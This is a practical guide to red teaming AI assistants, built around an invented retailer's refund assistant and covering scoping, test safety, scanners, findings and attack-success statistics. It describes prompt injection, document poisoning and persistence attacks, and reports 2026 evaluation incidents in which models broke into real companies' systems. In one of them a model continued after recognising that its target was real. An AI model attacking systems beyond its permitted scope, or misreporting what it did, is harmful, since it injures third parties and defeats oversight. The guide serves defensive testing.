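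Most of the employers described to Ren and colleagues offered no formal psychological support. One tester said that "we have to take responsibility for maintaining our own mental health". At another company, men who found it upsetting to review AI-generated pornography moved to other work or left, and managers gradually shifted the task and its distress to women, whom they considered less likely to quit.

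A company that outsources red teaming should write protections for testers' mental health into the contract. Pendse and colleagues note that many red teamers are not full-time employees, and so may lack benefits that would help them pay for treatment. Confidentiality agreements can make things worse if testers believe they aren't allowed to talk to a therapist, so the contract should include a plain statement that they are.

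### How many organisations test at all

Survey results vary widely, largely because the surveys measure different things. A 2025 Applause survey of more than 4,400 people found that about a third of organisations use rigorous testing such as red teaming, according to Data Centre Solutions' *Over 70% of global organisations are developing AI applications*. Applause sells testing, so a low figure helps its business. The figure may also include organisations that test rigorously without red teaming.

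THE Journal's *Education's AI Safety Blind Spot* (2026) reports a much lower figure for education, where only 6% of organisations had red teamed their AI. The figure comes from a survey of 225 security, IT and risk leaders in ten industries by Kiteworks, which sells data security software. If the industries were equally represented, about 22 respondents came from education, and 6% of them is one or two people. The figure might be roughly right, but a sample that small can't support a comparison with other industries.

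The SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, surveyed 536 cybersecurity and IT practitioners for a 2026 report. It says that 61% now use AI in red team work. These testers use AI as a tool, quite possibly to attack systems that contain no AI, so the figure does not show how many red team their AI.

SC Media's *Security risk assessments for AI tools nearly double* reports that 64% of business leaders in the World Economic Forum's 2026 cybersecurity survey said their organisations assess the security of their AI tools, almost twice the share a year earlier. An organisation can assess a tool without attacking it, for example by sending its supplier a questionnaire, so the figure is compatible with the IANS finding that most CISOs had not tested their AI systems.

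## Running a test from scope to report

Suppose the furniture retailer hires an outside firm to test its assistant for two weeks. The retailer recently gave the assistant the tool that issues refunds.

The firm could draw on two documents from OWASP. The *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) calls itself an introductory primer, and it lists techniques without setting out a full method. It divides the work into testing the model, the safeguards around it, the wider system, and how people and other software use it. It also lists activities in order, from scoping to retesting, but hardly explains them. The *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), published on 20 October, divides the work into eight successive phases. One phase is devoted to persistence, meaning whether an attack outlasts the conversation in which it happened.

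NeuralTrust (2026), a security vendor that contributed to the manual, describes each phase in the draft that OWASP opened for comment in July. Details may have changed since. The table applies OWASP's phases to a company like the retailer.

| Phase | Inputs | Decision | Output | Usual mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Inventory, threat model, budget | Which few goals to pursue, and what is off limits | Signed scope, rules and definitions of success | Asking the team to "find anything harmful" |
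| Reconnaissance | Test accounts and documentation | How much to tell the testers | A description of how the assistant works | Spending days on what an engineer could explain in an hour |
| Attack surface mapping | That description, permission lists, logs | Which routes to attack first | A map from every source of text to every tool | Copying an old architecture diagram |
| Exploitation | The map and the goals | When to abandon a line of attack | A log of all attempts, including failures | Taking the assistant's word for what it did |
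| Persistence | Attacks that worked | How long to leave them in place | A list of what survives a new session | Starting every test from a clean copy |
| Impact assessment | Logs of the working attacks | How severe each one is | Ratings, with reasons | Rating how shocking the text is |
| Reporting | Evidence and ratings | Who may read which parts | Findings that someone else can reproduce | Attaching a scanner's raw output |
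| Remediation | The findings | Who fixes each one, or accepts the risk | Repairs, new automated tests, monitoring rules | Treating the report as the end of the job |

### Turning a threat model into goals

OWASP's guide borrows four questions for threat modelling: what are we working on, what can go wrong, what will we do about it, and did we do a good enough job? The hard part for the retailer is deciding which of the things that can go wrong are worth testing.

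| What could go wrong | Who could cause it | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| A customer reads another customer's record | Anyone with an account | First goal |
| The assistant pays a refund that the returns policy forbids | Anyone with a genuine order | Second goal |
| A planted document changes what the assistant tells other people | Anyone who can upload a file | Third goal |
| The assistant writes something abusive | Any customer | Run a stored list of prompts |
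| Someone runs up the retailer's bill with a flood of requests | Any customer | Engineers check the spending limits |
| Someone copies the underlying model | A competitor | Leave to the AI company |

Each goal needs an unambiguous definition of success. The testers reach the first goal if they sign in as one invented customer and obtain any field from another customer's record. They reach the second only if money leaves the test payment account. If they obtain only a promise of a refund, they should record it separately as a content finding.

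Long or vague lists have a worse record than short ones, even though a short list may look like a way of hiding problems. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* found that the purpose of published exercises was often vague. A speaker at a workshop on NIST's guidelines said that many of the six industry exercises her group analysed had aims as broad as uncovering "harmful" behaviour. The report by Carnegie Mellon University (2024) suggests that such broad aims are meant to encourage exploration but can push testers towards whatever is easiest to explore, such as rude replies.

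Goals should also be chosen before tools. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates this with a bank testing its physical security. A tester who carries lockpicks can test the doors, but the lockpicks may give the tester away if the goal is to talk past the staff. If the retailer's firm arrives with a scanner and then chooses goals that the scanner can test, it will probably leave out the refund tool.

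Testers who work from a fixed list may, however, stop noticing anything else, so the retailer could keep two of the ten working days free to investigate whatever looks odd. It should also avoid paying by the finding, because that rewards the testing firm for reporting trivial problems. OWASP's guide suggests counting vulnerabilities as one measure of success, but says the real measure is whether the team properly tested the agreed scenarios.

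### What the testers should be able to reach

Testing the AI company's model alone would not reveal the old shared account behind the claims feature. OWASP's guide describes a similar real case, in which researchers demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Copilot at the 2024 Black Hat conference. Most of these attacks exploited weak search permissions to expose sensitive data, rather than weaknesses in the model.

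The guide's four areas show how much a test of the model alone would leave out:

- In the model, testers look for jailbreaks and for private training data that it repeats.
- Among the safeguards, they try to get past the standing instructions and filters, and to plant false material in the documents that the search function retrieves.
- In the wider system, they attack the account lookup, the refund tool, the logins and the software libraries.
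- In use, they check whether employees trust a claims summary too readily, and whether a mistake by the assistant spreads to other systems.

The guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI) likewise separates red teaming on individual prompts from red teaming of the entire system. Testers can also run some tests without the model. For example, it can be quicker to test a content filter with handwritten examples than to get a model to produce them.

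The retailer decides separately how much to tell the testers. In a black-box test, they get only what a customer gets. In a grey-box test, they also see some internal information, such as the standing instructions, the list of tools and the logs. An assumed-breach test starts as if an attack has already partly succeeded, for instance with a planted document already in the search index.

Black-box testing is less realistic than it sounds, because the firm has two weeks and a real attacker can spend six months on the assistant. OWASP's guide recommends considering grey-box or assumed-breach tests where a model is deeply connected to business processes, and an assistant that pays refunds surely qualifies. But one of the testers in China told Ren and colleagues that inside knowledge can make testers predictable. A reasonable compromise is to let the firm work as an ordinary customer on the first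 day and give it the documents on the second.

The testers need someone at the retailer they can reach by phone, but they do not need an administrator's password for the live system or a copy of the customer database.

OWASP warns in its guide that AI red teaming is of limited value in an organisation that lacks the foundations of secure software development. If the retailer has no record of which accounts its features run under, for example, the testers will spend their first week on work that the retailer's engineers should have done.

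### Keeping the test itself safe

A red team does things that would be crimes without permission. Before it starts, someone who can give that permission should sign a document that names the systems, dates, testers and permitted methods. The retailer doesn't own everything the assistant uses, so the AI company, the cloud host and the payment company may have to agree as well.

The testers should work on a separate copy of the assistant, with test accounts and invented customers. Invented data protects real people if an attack succeeds and makes success easier to recognise. If an invented customer's address appears nowhere else, any reply containing it proves a leak.

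The copy has to match the real system, however. An engineer setting it up might give the claims feature a new account with sensible permissions, and the test would then miss the worst fault in the real system. Someone should compare the copy's permissions with the original's before testing begins.

Stop rules define when the testers must stop work and call the named contact. Sensible triggers are seeing any real customer's data, contacting a system outside the agreed scope, or affecting the live service in any way. The retailer also needs a way to undo the testers' changes.

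#### The 2026 evaluation incidents

Several AI developers disclosed in 2026 that their models had attacked outside companies during tests of the models' hacking ability. In the most detailed account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into real systems, belonging to three organisations in all.

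In each run, the model's task was to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Its instructions stated that it had no internet access. The model did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its outside evaluator, Irregular. The instructions also set no limits on where it could look.

- In four runs, the fictional company had the same name as a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the fictional target, attacked the real company and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. It carried on even after its written reasoning had identified the system as real.
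- In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package in a public registry. The package stayed up for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it.
- In the sixth, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

The earliest incidents happened in April, but Anthropic did not find them until late July, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment. The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

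Meta made a similar disclosure in August. It blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular for giving one of Meta's models internet access, and said the model exploited a flaw in a third party's service (The Star, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). Mann cites an unnamed source who said the model also changed the victim's internal systems (*A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*). The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes a news report that Google's Gemini hacked three companies in May, also in a test run by Irregular, and that Google has confirmed it.

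After Anthropic's announcement, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern. Four companies are now known to have had incidents, but the report Willison quotes connects Irregular with incidents at all four, so the pattern may reflect one supplier's set-up as much as the industry.

In the retailer's test, the model is the target rather than the attacker. The developers wanted to know how well a model could break into computers, so they told it to attack. Anthropic also ran its models without the usual filters and monitoring. The retailer's assistant can look up accounts and pay refunds, but it has no tool for scanning the internet, so it is very unlikely to break into another company.

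The underlying mistakes are ordinary, though, and the retailer could easily make similar ones. The test copy might still send real emails. An invented customer's email address might belong to a real person, much as the fictional company's name belonged to a real company. The refund tool might still pay through the live payment account. Anthropic concluded that checking every route to the internet beforehand and watching the logs during the tests would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Similarly, before the testers arrive, an engineer at the retailer could try sending an email and a refund from the test copy and confirm that neither gets out.

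The difference narrows if the firm attacks with an AI agent, which may well have tools for scanning and breaking in. The retailer should then insist on network controls that confine the agent to the test copy, since telling it what is out of bounds is much weaker protection.

### From reconnaissance to a working attack

During reconnaissance, the testers learn about the system they are testing. NeuralTrust gives the example of inferring which family of models powers a system from how it refuses unsafe requests. OWASP's 2025 guide also suggests investigating the number of layers in the model's network, but that is hard to justify here because it would not help anyone obtain another customer's address. Learning which tools the assistant can call, and what each tool checks before it acts, is more useful.

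The testers then map every place where text enters the assistant, who can write there, and whose permissions apply when the model reads it. When a customer types in the chat box, that customer's permissions apply. An uploaded "proof of purchase" is more dangerous because an employee may open it later through the claims feature. Customers can also write delivery notes in their own account records, which the lookup tool passes to the model. The returns policy is harder to tamper with, but changing it would affect everyone.

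A map drawn from the official diagram will omit anything an engineer added in a hurry. Logs are a better source because they record which features called the lookup tool last month. The testers in the example find the claims feature and its old shared account this way.

Exploitation is the phase that most people picture when they hear "red teaming". The testers choose from several classes of attack according to the goal:

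- Direct prompt injection could persuade the assistant to misuse the refund tool, which would cost the retailer money.
- Indirect injection through an uploaded file could expose another customer's record.
- Poisoning the documents behind the search function could give many customers false information.
- Instructions hidden in an image could do any of these things, if the assistant accepts photographs of damaged furniture.

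A model that refuses a prompt once may comply later, so OWASP's guide suggests setting a threshold based on repeated trials, such as flagging a prompt that works after 15 attempts. A dishonest customer could make that many attempts within an hour. Testers should record every attempt, including the failures, so that someone can later calculate the attack success rate.

Testers also need to check the refund tool's own log, because the conversation may not show what really happened. An assistant can say it has issued a refund when it hasn't, or decline the request after the payment has already gone through.

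### What garak and PyRIT do, and what they leave to people

Scanners do much of the repetitive work in this phase. *garak* (Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues, 2024) describes how NVIDIA's scanner works. *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026), a joint project with the OWASP AI Exchange, assesses Microsoft's toolkit for testing agents. Both tools send inputs to a target, evaluate the replies and record the results.

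| Step | garak | PyRIT | Left to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Built-in "probes", each for one kind of weakness, and automatic variations on them | Prompts that the user supplies, sent singly or developed over a conversation | Choosing goals and inventing attacks on this application |
| Target | Almost anything that takes in and returns text | Common model services and web interfaces; others need extra programming | Connecting the whole assistant and not just its model |
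| Judge | Keyword searches and trained classifiers | Often another language model, which answers yes or no or gives a score from 1 to 5 | Correcting wrong verdicts and checking what the tools did |
| Report | A log of every attempt, a list of successful attacks and a summary page | Stored conversations and scores, ready to export | Explaining the cause and the consequence |

A garak probe can automatically send thousands of prompts in a run, but its judgement of the responses is less dependable. Derczynski and colleagues describe determining when a model has gone wrong as a severely challenging open problem. Their keyword detectors look for phrases that usually accompany a successful attack, so each one catches a single known problem and misses anything new. Trained classifiers are more flexible, but they too were built to recognise particular types of output.

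Neither tool comes with rules for what the retailer allows. Reading a customer their own address when they ask is good service, but reading them somebody else's is a serious leak. Derczynski and colleagues point out that a weakness in one setting may not matter in another. The retailer can add a simple detector that searches every reply for the invented customers' addresses. It would probably be more reliable than any of the general detectors.

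PyRIT has a more basic limitation when the assistant can take actions. The Cloud Security Alliance explains that PyRIT evaluates the text of the replies and cannot check which tools an agent used, what permissions it had or how its memory changed. The evaluators put PyRIT's support at 80% for testing how an agent responds to hostile prompts, but only 40% for checking the behaviour of the whole system. These are rough ratings, not measured detection rates. The lower one matters for the retailer because PyRIT alone cannot show whether the assistant used the refund tool. To check that, the testers would have to connect PyRIT to the refund log.

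The evaluation also describes PyRIT as difficult for beginners. It comes without an official library of attacks, and many of the models a tester might use to generate attacks refuse to do so. The results depend partly on which model attacks and which model judges. An expert still has to direct the work and investigate promising results.

Poor scanner results need to be interpreted as carefully as good ones. OWASP's guide points out that a failing model may have been given tests designed for a different kind of model. The summary page can also mislead, because, as Derczynski and colleagues note, grouping the same garak results under different lists of risks changes which problems appear at the top.

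These tools are becoming easier to set up. The Cloud Security Alliance mentions BlackIce, a free package from the software company Databricks that bundles 14 of them, including PyRIT. A firm that charges the retailer $40,000 should therefore be charging mainly for its people's judgement.

### Persistence and impact

Once an attack works, the testers check how long it lasts. In the retailer's case, they could plant a document, close the conversation, and return the next day as a different customer to see whether the assistant still follows the document's instructions. They could then delete the account that uploaded the document and check again. If the search index keeps a copy, the instructions will remain after the account is gone. Testers who reset the system after every attempt, which is otherwise good practice, would miss this.

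This phase also covers escalation, which means pushing the assistant into actions it should not be able to take. A tester who can read a record might try to change its delivery address. The stop rules matter most here, because each step takes the testers further from the systems they planned to touch. The testers must also remove everything they planted and give the retailer a list of it.

To assess impact, the testers estimate what a real attacker could have done with the same access. One invented customer's address and the permissions of the shared account are enough to show that the whole customer database was exposed, so the testers don't need to download it.

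OWASP's guide offers four levels of severity for organisations that have none of their own. Critical means an immediate risk to safety or security, high means a significant impact that needs a rapid response, medium means a problem for planned repair, and low means a minor issue to track. The exposed records would be critical. An abusive reply is far more memorable, but for this retailer it is probably medium or low. The managers who own the risk should agree to the ratings, since they will have to pay for the repairs.

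### A model finding

A good finding lets an engineer who wasn't at the test reproduce the attack and understand why it worked. The invented example below follows the basic record that Microsoft's team keeps and adds what an engineer needs to fix the flaw.

| Part of the finding | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title | The assistant pays refunds after the 30-day returns period |
| Version tested | Dates and version numbers of the application, model and standing instructions |
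| Attacker | A customer with an account and one genuine order; no technical skill needed |
| What happened | Over several messages, the tester persuaded the assistant that an exception applied. The assistant then called the refund tool. The exact messages are in a restricted annex |
| Evidence | The conversation, the refund tool's log and the test payment account, from which $900 was missing |
| Repeatability | 6 successes in 20 fresh conversations |
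| Consequence | Any customer could recover the full price of an old order and keep the furniture |
| Severity | High. The loss is real, but the attacker has to use a traceable account |
| Cause | The 30-day rule appears only in the standing instructions. The refund tool does not check the date of the order |
| Recommended repair | Make the tool reject late orders and send exceptions to an employee |
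| Until then | Switch the refund tool off |
| Owner and deadline | The head of the payments team, within two weeks |
| Still unknown | Whether customers have already done this. The refund logs should show it |

The entry on the cause matters most. Without it, the retailer would probably add a stern warning to the standing instructions, which might only cut the successes from 6 to 2. A date check in the refund tool stops late refunds however persuasive the customer is.

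The exact messages belong in an annex because the main report will circulate widely. NeuralTrust lists executives, engineers and compliance staff as the report's readers, and only the engineers need a working attack.

In the last phase of OWASP's manual, the retailer assigns the repairs and the testers help make the results last. NeuralTrust describes pairing each confirmed attack with a detection rule. It also describes keeping successful attacks as automated tests, as NVIDIA does with garak. The contract should cover this work and a repeat of the attack after the repair, because otherwise the testing firm will have moved on to another client by the time the payments team has a question.

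### How to tell a real engagement from a scan with a cover page

Buying a scan is fine at the price of a scan, but not when a supplier runs a free tool overnight, puts its logo on the output and calls it a red team exercise. OWASP publishes criteria for choosing suppliers, which it says help buyers recognise superficial "jailbreak-only" offerings. Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* summarised them in February 2026. Several of the checks below come from that summary, and the others follow from the engagement just described.

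1. Look for the agreed goals. The report should say what the testers tried for each goal, including the ones they never reached. A scan typically reports categories of prompts.
2. Find an attack that makes sense only for this application. If the findings would read the same with a bank's name in place of the retailer's, the testers probably didn't study the assistant. Help Net Security describes passing off stock jailbreaks as original work as a major warning sign.
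3. Check the evidence for what the assistant did. A finding about refunds should cite the refund tool's log as well as the chat.
4. Ask for an attack that took several messages, and one that the testers followed into a later session.
5. Ask who confirmed the serious findings by hand. OWASP's criteria treat human verification of these as a basic expectation.
6. Choose one finding and have an engineer reproduce it from the report alone. Because replies vary, the engineer may need several attempts, and the report should say roughly how many.
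7. Ask how the supplier calculated any overall score. "Security rating: 87" means nothing if the supplier can't explain what would make it 88.
8. Ask where the prompts, replies and retailer's data went, how long the supplier will keep them, and whether it sent any to another company's model.
9. Read the part on what the testers did not cover. Every two-week test leaves something out, so a supplier that claims complete coverage is either careless or hoping the buyer is.
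10. If the report contains no serious findings, ask for the log of attempts. A competent team can fail to break a well-built assistant, but it will have ten days of failures to show for it.

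## Measuring the results

Suppose the furniture retailer's testers try 20 scenarios for misusing the refund tool, such as claiming on a late order or sending the money to a different card. They make 50 attempts at each, and 20 of the 1,000 attempts work, a success rate of 2%. That rate is the same whether all 20 successes came from one scenario, which is 5% of the scenarios, or each scenario succeeded once.

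### What the rate counts

An attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that a judge counts as successful, given stated definitions of an attempt and a success. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name is misleading, because published rates often give the share of goals that attackers reached, regardless of how many tries each goal took.

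The July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, the document Anthropic published about the model's testing, reports both. These results are for the model with extended thinking (written reasoning before it answers) and without added safeguards:

| Test | Attempts per scenario | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 |
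| Browser use | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 |

Attackers broke a third of the coding scenarios but only one computer use scenario, though the two settings had similar success rates per attempt. The 0.54% rate for computer use comes to about 15 successes in 2,800 attempts, all in that scenario.

The two measures can even move in opposite directions. When Anthropic added a safeguard to another model, Claude Mythos 5, the share of successful attempts in the coding test fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11. This may well be chance, but someone could make the safeguard look helpful or harmful by reporting only one of the measures.

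Teams also define an attempt differently. In the public contests on Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, an attempt is one user message. Participants sent 5.7 million messages, 2.8% of which produced a break. Of the 4,508 participants, 1,179 produced at least one break, a success rate of 26% per person. If one of the retailer's testers needs eight messages to talk the assistant into a refund, that is one success in one attempt when the whole conversation counts as an attempt, or one in eight when each message does.

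The rate also depends on what the team attacks and how it is configured. Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in a web browser succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone and 1.4% with its improved safeguards. It counted only the attacks that the model encountered, because different models take different routes through a website. The same model's clean record in computer use, mentioned earlier, depended on extended thinking. With extended thinking off, attackers succeeded within 200 attempts 28.6% of the time, according to Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5. The retailer therefore needs to know whether a quoted rate is for the bare model or for something closer to its own assistant.

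An attack can count as successful even when the model's answer is harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 "harmful" prompts meant to violate AI companies' usage policies. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, they judged that one clearly violated OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed. Answering such questions can be helpful, but it gives a model a high attack success rate.

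### Why rates from different teams are rarely comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, say that attack success rates can be compared only if they estimate the same kind of quantity and each measures it accurately. They liken breaking the first condition to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one.

A well-known jailbreaking study reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for an older one. The study gave the older method one response per prompt. For its own method, it generated 392 responses per prompt and used the most promising. A prompt that works only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. Much of the reported advantage could therefore have come from the extra tries.

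Chouldechova and colleagues tested how much repetition alone could do by sending plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to a small Llama 2 model from Meta. They sampled 50 responses to each request at a high "temperature", the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same model, although with a different judge.

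One study found that changing the temperature barely affected the average success rate of a single try, except at the highest settings, but strongly affected the chance of at least one success in 49 tries. A report that leaves out the temperature or the number of tries is therefore hard to interpret.

Journalists also compare results from different tests. A table in VentureBeat gives attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 a success rate of 4.7% at one attempt and 0% at 200. An attack that succeeds on the first attempt also counts as a success within 200, so the numbers must come from different tests. The 0% is from a test of computer use with extended thinking. VentureBeat labels the 4.7% "coding", but it comes from a benchmark of attacks on models that use tools.

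Even one company's results can be hard to compare over time. No attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 in that computer-use test, but VentureBeat reports that attacks on its successor, Opus 4.6, succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts, also with extended thinking and no safeguards. The increase may reflect a harder test more than a weaker model, because Anthropic had said after the Opus 4.5 result that it would develop stronger attacks.

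### What happens when attackers keep trying

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt at an attack succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k. An attack that works 2% of the time therefore has a 64% chance of working at least once in 50 attempts.

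The figures that VentureBeat labels as coding results are a good test of this formula. *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult* (Willison, 2025) transcribes them from Anthropic's chart, along with the figures for four other models. The predictions in the table start from each model's rate at one attempt.

| Model, with thinking | 1 attempt | 10 attempts: reported | 10 attempts: predicted | 100 attempts: reported | 100 attempts: predicted |
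|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 38% | 63.0% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.3% | 41.9% | 53% | 72.4% | over 99% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.3% | 51.1% | 58% | 85.6% | over 99% |
| GPT-5.1 | 12.6% | 58.2% | 74% | 87.8% | over 99% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5% | 60.7% | 74% | 92.0% | over 99% |

The formula overestimates the success rate every time, and by a lot at 100 attempts. The most likely reason is that some targets resist attacks far better than others. Suppose attacks never succeed against 37% of the targets, and each attempt on the other 63% succeeds 7.5% of the time. The average success rate would then be 4.7% after one attempt, about 34% after 10, and 63% after 100, almost exactly what Anthropic reported for Opus 4.5. Other mixtures of targets would also fit these results. The curve would also flatten if later attempts were near-copies of earlier ones that had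 failed.

In this invented mixture, an attacker with ten attempts has a 54% chance of succeeding against a weak target and no chance against a strong one. The retailer needs to know which kind its refund tool is, and it can't learn that from an average success rate.

Opus 4.5's real coding results were much better than the mislabelled ones. With extended thinking, Anthropic's system card reports attack success rates of 0.3% at one attempt and 10.0% within 200 attempts. Without it, the rates were 0.7% and 17.5%. The formula would have predicted about 45% within 200 attempts with extended thinking and 75% without it.

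The tool-use figures also do not represent attacks in general. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes the attacks as "very strong", and Gray Swan chose them because they worked on several models. An ordinary attacker's first attempt would probably be less successful, but an attacker who studied a particular application might do better.

Anthropic has since retired that benchmark because its models were scoring near the maximum. Its replacement covers only indirect prompt injection, and Gray Swan built it with the UK's AI Security Institute and others from the results of a public competition. The Opus 5 system card reports these rates:

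| Model | 1 attempt | Within 15 attempts | Predicted for 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 38% |

Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards, but it tested its competitors' models through their public services, which may have had extra safeguards. If anything, this should have favoured the competitors.

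The newest figures come from Gray Swan's tracker. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Argon's rate is slightly higher than the 2.0% for Opus 5, but that ranking may not hold because the tracker refers to version 2.0 of the benchmark, while Anthropic used an edition from early 2026.

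### How much a clean result proves

Suppose the retailer's testers make 300 independent attempts and none succeeds. The true success rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, the chance of 300 failures in a row is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the result rules out a much higher rate with 95% confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives a good approximation of this upper limit. With no successes, the limit is about 6% after 50 attempts and 0.1% after 3,000.

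This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. In Anthropic's browser test of Opus 5 with its strongest safeguards, attackers made 10 attempts in each of 129 scenarios and never succeeded. Treating all 1,290 attempts as independent gives an upper limit of about 0.2% on the success rate. However, attempts at the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together, as the computer-use results show. Counting each scenario once gives a limit of 2.3%, which is the safer figure to quote.

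Even the higher limit covers only attacks like those the testers tried. The calculation treats the attempts as a random sample from a larger collection of attacks, much as a poll samples voters, but testers cannot sample attacks that have not been invented yet. If the retailer's testers sent 300 typed messages and never uploaded a document, their clean result is no evidence about attacks that use planted documents.

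*The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a commissioned test of an AI coding agent in which the reported attack success rate was 0.00% over 72 scenarios, each run ten times. An independent researcher's targeted attack later succeeded roughly 60 to 80% of the time on a small sample. Both results can be correct, because the 72 scenarios apparently did not include an attack like the researcher's, and more runs of the same scenarios would not have found it.

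Good results on commonly used robustness tests are also becoming less informative. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models have already saturated these tests, meaning that they score too well for the tests to reveal much.

### Correcting for a judge that makes mistakes

All these calculations assume that attacks have been correctly sorted into successes and failures. Two numbers describe how accurately an automated judge does this: sensitivity, the share of successful attacks it labels as successes, and specificity, the share of failed attacks it labels as failures.

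The observed rate combines the successes that the judge catches with the failures that it mistakes for successes:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Rearranging this gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, and it labels 8% of the attacks on the retailer's assistant as successful. The true rate is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1), or 0.03 / 0.85, which is about 3.5%. In 1,000 attempts, the judge would correctly label about 32 of the 35 real successes but also count about 48 of the 965 failures as successes, so most of the 80 reported successes would be mistakes.

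The corrected rate depends heavily on the estimate of specificity. If the judge's specificity were 0.93, the same observed 8% would imply a true rate of 1.2%, and at 0.97 it would imply 5.7%. People have to estimate specificity by checking a sample of verdicts by hand, and a few dozen verdicts aren't enough to reliably distinguish 0.93 from 0.97. If the observed rate were only 3%, the formula would give a negative rate at a specificity of 0.95, which would mean that the specificity estimate is wrong or that the observed rate is low by chance.

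When successes are rare, replacing the judge is better than correcting its results. For its browser test of Opus 4.5, Anthropic used a language model judge that recognised nearly all real successes but sometimes reported false ones. The test of Opus 5 used a program that checked whether the attack had worked in the test environment. The retailer can do the same by checking the refund log. It still needs a judge for abusive replies, because logs don't record whether a reply is rude.

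A judge can also be harsher on one model than on another. Chouldechova and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which two systems both fail half the time and a judge is right about 80% of each system's replies. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each system, it reports an attack success rate of 60% for one and 46% for the other. They also cite a real case in which two judges often mistook a safe habit of Claude 2.1 for harmful behaviour but rarely made this mistake with other models. They therefore recommend reporting a judge's error rates separately for each system and, where it matters, for each method of attack.

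### Counting weaknesses and rating their severity

A thousand successful attacks may share one cause. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports on researchers who used two automated tools to attack the same small model. One tool produced 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers then retrained a copy of the model on each collection and attacked both copies with methods absent from both collections. At worst, these attacks hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in 19 of 40 tasks and the other copy in 11.

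The test had only forty tasks, and the researchers deliberately chose ones in which simple attacks had already worked. But the larger collection also did worse in three of their four experiments. The researchers think the tools tended to find one trick and keep rewording it. The retailer's report should therefore group successful attacks by cause. If 200 messages all worked because the refund tool never checks the order date, the retailer has one weakness.

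Severity measures how much a weakness matters, which a success rate leaves out. Suppose that 1,000 attempts to provoke the assistant produce 100 rude replies, and 1,000 attempts on the refund tool produce one forbidden refund of $900. The success rates are 10% and 0.1%. If the retailer sent a $5 voucher for each rude reply, the vouchers would cost $500, less than the one refund. Most of the rude replies would also go to people who had deliberately provoked the assistant.

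An attacker could also get the refund more than once. At a success rate of 0.1%, about 700 independent attempts give a 50% chance of at least one success, and a script could send that many messages overnight. If the retailer blocked an account after five rejected refund requests, the chance would fall to about 0.5% per account. A severity rating should account for how many attempts a real attacker could make before someone noticed. Anthropic says it deliberately favors attackers in this respect in its own tests, because repeated attempts against a real system make detection more likely.

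Whoever rates severity should also consider whether the harm can be undone and how many people one attack could reach. The retailer can apologise for a rude reply and might recover a refund from a customer it can identify, but it cannot take back a home address disclosed to a stranger. The newer Gray Swan benchmark tests only for irreversible harmful actions, such as leaking private data, destroying data or making unintended payments. The older one counted unauthorised payments and prohibited text in the same overall rate, so two models with equal scores could pose very different risks.

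It is better to report the number of separate weaknesses at each level of severity than a single average. An average that combined rude replies with stolen refunds would mostly measure rudeness, because rude replies are easier to get.

### What a report must state

The retailer doesn't need an attack success rate to justify repairing the refund tool after one successful attack. But if a supplier reports a rate, the report needs enough detail for someone else to interpret it. The entries below are invented.

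| What to state | A usable entry |
|---|---|
| Target | Version numbers of the model, the application and the standing instructions; test dates; which tools and guardrails were on |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, extended thinking on or off, and the limit on the length of replies |
| Attacker | A customer with one genuine order and no inside knowledge |
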